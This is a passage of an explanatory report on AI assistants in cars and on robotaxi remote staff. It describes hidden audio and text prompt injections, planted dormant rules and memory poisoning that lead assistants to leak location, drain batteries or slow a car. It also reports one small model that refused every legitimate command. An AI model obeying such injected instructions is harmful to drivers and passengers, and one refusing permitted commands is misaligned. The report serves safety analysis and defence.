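| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 | 0 | 17 |

The two Llama models are small enough to run inside a car, which would protect privacy and let them work without a phone signal. The larger one made more correct decisions but wrongly approved nearly four times as many commands as the smaller one. With only general advice about vehicle safety, the smaller one wrongly approved nothing, but it also refused all 41 commands it should have carried out.

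These scenarios contained no attacks, and the models always received accurate information about the speaker and the car. Afroze and colleagues also warn against treating the error rates as accident probabilities, because the scenarios don't reflect how often drivers give each command. They conclude that independent software should check permissions and the vehicle's state before any function runs.

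CAR-bench, another test of in-car assistants, gives the model 58 connected tools and 19 rules to follow, according to *TRACE* (2026). A second model plays the driver and sometimes makes ambiguous requests. The benchmark repeats each task and measures how often the assistant succeeds every time. This is demanding, because an assistant with an independent 80% chance on each attempt would succeed three times in a row only 51% of the time. Stappen and colleagues report that even leading reasoning models succeeded on every attempt in fewer than half of the ambiguous tasks. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) therefore describes a CAR-bench competition entry in which a language model proposes actions but fixed software decides whether they go ahead.

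### Attacks on the assistant

An attacker could hide a command in sound. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to alter audio so that a model follows hidden instructions while a listener notices little more than a slight echo. They tested it on 13 open models that take sound as input. Six kinds of attack had average success rates between 79% and 96%, and the effects included unauthorised tool calls, according to CyberInsider. In *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) found that manipulated noise can also work when played aloud.

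Neither team tested a car, where road noise might interfere. However, *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025), a survey, cites an earlier experiment in which inaudible voice commands operated several features of an Audi. Waymo's assistant is harder to reach this way because it stays inactive until the rider presses a button, but during a conversation it could still pick up sound from a video playing on the rider's phone.

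Attackers could also reach a car's assistant through text. Stappen and colleagues analysed the risks when an assistant reads messages or exchanges information with outside agents, such as one that books restaurants. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which they examined, verifies which agent sent a message but not whether its contents are safe. It also does not distinguish an agent's instructions from a person's, the same weakness Bankr had with Grok's reply.

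As with the false memories planted in crypto agents, the attacker's text can lie dormant until an ordinary event triggers it. In one scenario, a planted rule makes the assistant send out the car's location whenever the temperature rises above 25°C. In others, the assistant runs the air conditioning until the battery is low, or reads out a private medical appointment in front of colleagues. A text message might also persuade the driver to give the harmful command himself, and then checking his voice wouldn't help. Stappen and colleagues identified these attacks by analysis and didn't measure how often they would succeed.

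There is some evidence that assistants outside cars have similar weaknesses. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a study that rated 73% of the threats it analysed as high or critical risk. The researchers told Google about the threats, and Google added defences. They estimated that such measures could lower the risk to between very low and medium.

None of these studies reached the steering or brakes of a real car. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) describes language-model components as not yet part of safety-critical control loops. Eslami and Yu came closest. They proposed a design in which a personal assistant passes the driver's wishes to a second agent that suggests how to drive. In a case study that used only models and no vehicle, a false entry in the assistant's memory lowered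 the target speed from 80 to 40 km/h. A rule-based safety check approved the change, presumably because 40 km/h is an ordinary speed, but on a fast road drivers behind might not expect the slowdown.

### Headlights, destinations and warnings

Lynk & Co responded to the crash with an over-the-air update. The company said headlights "can only be turned off manually while the vehicle is in motion", according to Global Times. This fixed limit is a good one because drivers hardly ever need to turn off their headlights by voice at speed. It also takes the decision away from the model. In tests by Afroze and colleagues, GPT-4o left an action to the driver's own controls in only 13 of the 20 cases where it should have.

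A rule limiting the assistant's control of headlights should apply only to turning them off. Turning them on is nearly always safe, so the assistant should still be able to do it, particularly for a driver whose headlights have just gone out and who can't find the switch. Other carmakers may need similar rules. A later report by Internet Info Agency (2026) describes a comparable fault in the Zeekr 001, and InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* mentions owners' tests that suggested other brands might be affected.

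Setting a fixed rule for destinations is harder because people often change them while driving. A driver would probably notice a wrong turn on the way home but not in an unfamiliar city, and a robotaxi passenger may not be watching the road. Waymo's prototype avoided the problem by leaving destination changes to the app. In an ordinary car, the navigation software could display the full address and wait for the driver to accept it. The software should take the address from the route itself rather than from the assistant's description, for the same reason that a bank should display the actual payee.

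False warnings can be dangerous even if the assistant controls nothing. Stappen and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker injects a message that the engine is about to fail, which could frighten a driver into stopping on a motorway. An assistant can also leave out a warning that the driver needs. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) describes a contest to find such omissions in two assistants that answer questions from a car's manual, one of them supplied by BMW. The contest tested reliability and didn't involve an attacker. Carmakers can reduce both risks by having ordinary software control the usual warning lights, so that the assistant can explain a warning but can't create or clear one.

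Asking the driver to confirm would probably have prevented the Lynk & Co crash if the question had been "Turn off the headlights?", but "Turn off the lights?" would have helped much less. Stappen and colleagues warn that drivers have little attention to spare and may agree to requests they would otherwise question. They cite research in which a voice interaction distracted drivers for up to 27 seconds after it ended, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel 750 metres. Blocking a command is safer than asking for confirmation when nobody needs the function while driving.

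## Remote staff who confirm decisions for driverless cars

A robotaxi has no driver to confirm an unusual decision, so operators employ people to do this from an office, sometimes on another continent. In principle, these people could catch the mistakes of a manipulated driving model. Two well-documented Waymo failures, neither of them an attack, suggest how far they can be relied on. In December 2025, Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco during a power cut caused by a fire at an electricity substation. A month later, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

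### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person gives a driverless car information or advice while the car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes, whereas in remote driving the person operates them over a network.

In February 2026 the US senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. The truck company Aurora replied that its remote staff can't drive its trucks. The trucks' design doesn't allow remote control of steering, braking or acceleration, so an outsider couldn't drive one this way either, according to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo protected its cabin assistant in the same way, by leaving out functions.

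Tesla's remote staff can drive its cars. In its letter to Markey, Tesla described this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Staff can take over only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Waymo's letter describes an exchange that goes roughly as follows:

1. The car's software encounters an ambiguous situation and sends a request.
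2. Another program assigns the request to a free worker with the right training.
3. The worker answers a question or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle.
4. The car's software decides whether to use the advice.

The car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for a remote worker to reply, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. A one-way message takes about 150 milliseconds from the company's US centres and 250 from the Philippines. The whole exchange, including the time a person needs to look and respond, takes "a matter of seconds". Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that the worker's advice is "just one additional input", The Blaze reported.

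About 70 of these workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). One person can cover about 43 cars because nobody watches a particular car, and each worker handles one request and then returns to a shared pool. Roughly half of the workers are in the Philippines, and a specialist team in the US handles collisions and other emergencies.

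It is hard to tell how much the cars depend on remote staff. All seven companies refused to say how often they intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo says only that its cars now send far fewer requests per mile than they used to.

### The San Francisco power cut

The substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the software sometimes also requested confirmation from remote staff, a precaution from the company's early days on the road. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

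Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Some signals had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, so some stood at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and in more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo staff or tow trucks collected another 62, the company told KQED (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). KQED's figure of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis is the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

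Waymo points out that not every stop involved a dark traffic signal, since a car can also stand for two minutes in a traffic jam. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the number of long waits for remote staff. Waymo at first withheld the figure as confidential.

The city's account is more critical. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven incidents.

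The city recorded at least four incidents in which emergency crews moved a driverless car themselves, while Waymo knew of two. One of these cars was already blocking the road when firefighters reached the substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so Waymo's backlog can't easily explain why it stopped, though the fire might. The city acknowledges that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

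Staffing may not have been the only cause of the slow answers. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* quotes a Waymo spokesperson who said that the outage's effect on local connectivity had also delayed some confirmations. In its later filing, Waymo blames only the volume of requests. If connectivity contributed to the delays, extra staff would have helped less.

The robotaxis were also hard to clear because some were blocking others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, argues that someone may have to move particular cars first to break up such a jam. That may be hard for a system that handles every car separately.

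Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives said they had improved emergency staffing but couldn't give numbers. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer, wants regulators to demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could damage roads and phone networks as well as the power supply.

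### Fifty people or five hundred

The number of remote workers who are busy at any moment is

$$\text{cars} \times \text{requests per car per minute} \times \text{minutes per answer}$$

Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request every ten minutes, and a worker needs 30 seconds to answer each one. The cars send 100 requests a minute, which keeps 50 people busy (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5). If something unusual happens and each car sends a request every minute, the same fleet needs 500 people.

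If only 50 people are working that evening, they can still answer only 100 requests a minute. Suppose each car waits for its answer, then drives for a minute before it needs another. At any moment, about 100 of the 1,000 cars will be driving, 50 will be getting an answer, and 850 will be stopped in the queue, where each waits about eight and a half minutes. This happens even though the staff answer as many requests a minute as on a normal evening.

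These figures are invented. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests it received on 20 December or the average time its staff took to answer, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for the power cut.

An operator is unlikely to keep 450 extra people ready for a rare emergency, so it makes more sense to reduce the number of requests. Waymo's regional marking does this by applying one answer to every car in the area. But if someone set the marking wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, every car in the region might become less cautious at once. Waymo should therefore protect the marking at least as well as it protects individual workers' accounts.

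### A wrong answer beside a school bus

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was facing the other way, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened next, partly from video, in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

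1. The Waymo stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Its software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them right behind the Waymo, so drivers at the scene did no better than the worker in Michigan. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board had not yet determined a probable cause.

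It isn't clear why the worker answered wrongly. Markey's office asks whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown them an outdated picture. The worker was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain this error. The bus was standing still, so a delay of a fraction of a second would have mattered little. A poor view or a hasty look seems more likely, though this is a guess.

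Markey's office also argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's most specific promise is that a car will refuse an unsafe *path*, which may well be true. If a cyclist is about to enter a path that a worker suggests, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. The car has much less information for catching a wrong answer to a factual question, because it sent the question when its own software was unsure. If the lane beside the bus was empty, a collision check would have found nothing wrong with driving on.

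The car had correctly stopped, but the worker's answer, which was meant to be a safeguard, made the outcome worse.

This was one incident in a longer series. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a media report about a car in Atlanta that September. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents by late January 2026, none involving a collision. By then the NTSB had begun its own inquiry. It later began investigating another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

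The problem evidently continued after the software update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA is examining how the cars' software behaves around buses, and one wrong answer from a remote worker doesn't explain the other incidents.

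### If the driving model is manipulated

None of the attack studies described earlier included remote staff, so the following points are untested inferences from those studies and from Waymo's two failures.

A manipulated model may never request help from remote staff. Waymo's staff respond when the car's software finds a situation ambiguous, but a successful attack can make a model wrong with high confidence. If a patch on a bus shelter hides a pedestrian at the crossing from the model, that pedestrian won't trigger a request. Another component would have to send one, for instance when the radar detects an obstacle that the model's plan ignores, or when a detour sign doesn't match the map. If a person is in the way, though, there is no time to ask anyone, so the automatic safety checker needs to brake.

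When the car does send a request, how much the worker can help depends on the kind of attack. A worker who looks at the camera image will probably see the pedestrian beside the bus shelter, because the patch affects the model and not the human eye. A false detour sign is more dangerous because a worker in Michigan may also mistake it for a real one, and may know the street less well than a local driver. Checking a list of registered roadworks would help more than looking at the sign again.

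The wording of the request also matters. Motional, another robotaxi company, says its cars can send staff a proposed plan to approve. If an attacker has manipulated the model, the plan may be wrong while its description sounds reasonable, much as a bank customer may approve a payment that his agent has described misleadingly. The worker should therefore see the unprocessed camera images, and the operator could ask the worker to describe the scene before showing the plan. That would slow each answer, and the staffing calculation shows how much extra seconds add to the cost.

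A collision can also happen before remote staff answer. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 42 metres in three seconds. In January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but still hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote worker phoned the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. No one had manipulated this car either, but the collision would still have come before the remote worker's response if someone had.

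Finally, an attacker might try to provoke many requests at once by making many cars uncertain, without needing to make any of them do something dangerous. A single confusing sign affects only the cars that pass it, so repeating the San Francisco evening would take much more effort. But a few stalled cars in a narrow street can block a fire engine, and a large enough surge could slow down answers in other cities because the staff work from a shared pool. Waymo's new alert should help, provided that someone can quickly tell a prank from a power cut. The regional marking is less suitable because it makes cars less hesitant, which is the wrong response if the attacker's signs misdirect them.

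### What happens without an answer

The operators reply that a car doesn't depend on remote staff for its immediate safety. Waymo says its cars avoid collisions by themselves, and that their requests to staff aren't designed to help with this. If the connection fails, its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Aurora requires a truck to stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by leaving the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its cars wouldn't act on outdated advice that conflicts with what is around them.

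The operators' description of remote staff as advisers rather than drivers is a good answer to the worry about slow connections. A remote driver who sees a pedestrian a third of a second late may hit them, while an equally late adviser usually just keeps the car waiting. The power cut also fits that description fairly well, since the harm the city reported came from stopped cars.

But stopping in the road put whoever was waiting for the ambulance at risk. In many cases, the cars in San Francisco had a working connection but were in a long queue for remote staff, so they waited in the road instead of pulling over. An operator could set a time limit on the wait, after which the car leaves the lane if it can. The limit would have to be short at a junction and could be longer in a car park.

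The reply also depends on the car's own software being sound. A car can reject bad advice only if it detects the danger, and it can pull over safely only if it recognises a safe place. If an attacker has manipulated the model that makes these judgements, losing the remote worker means losing one of the few people who might have noticed.
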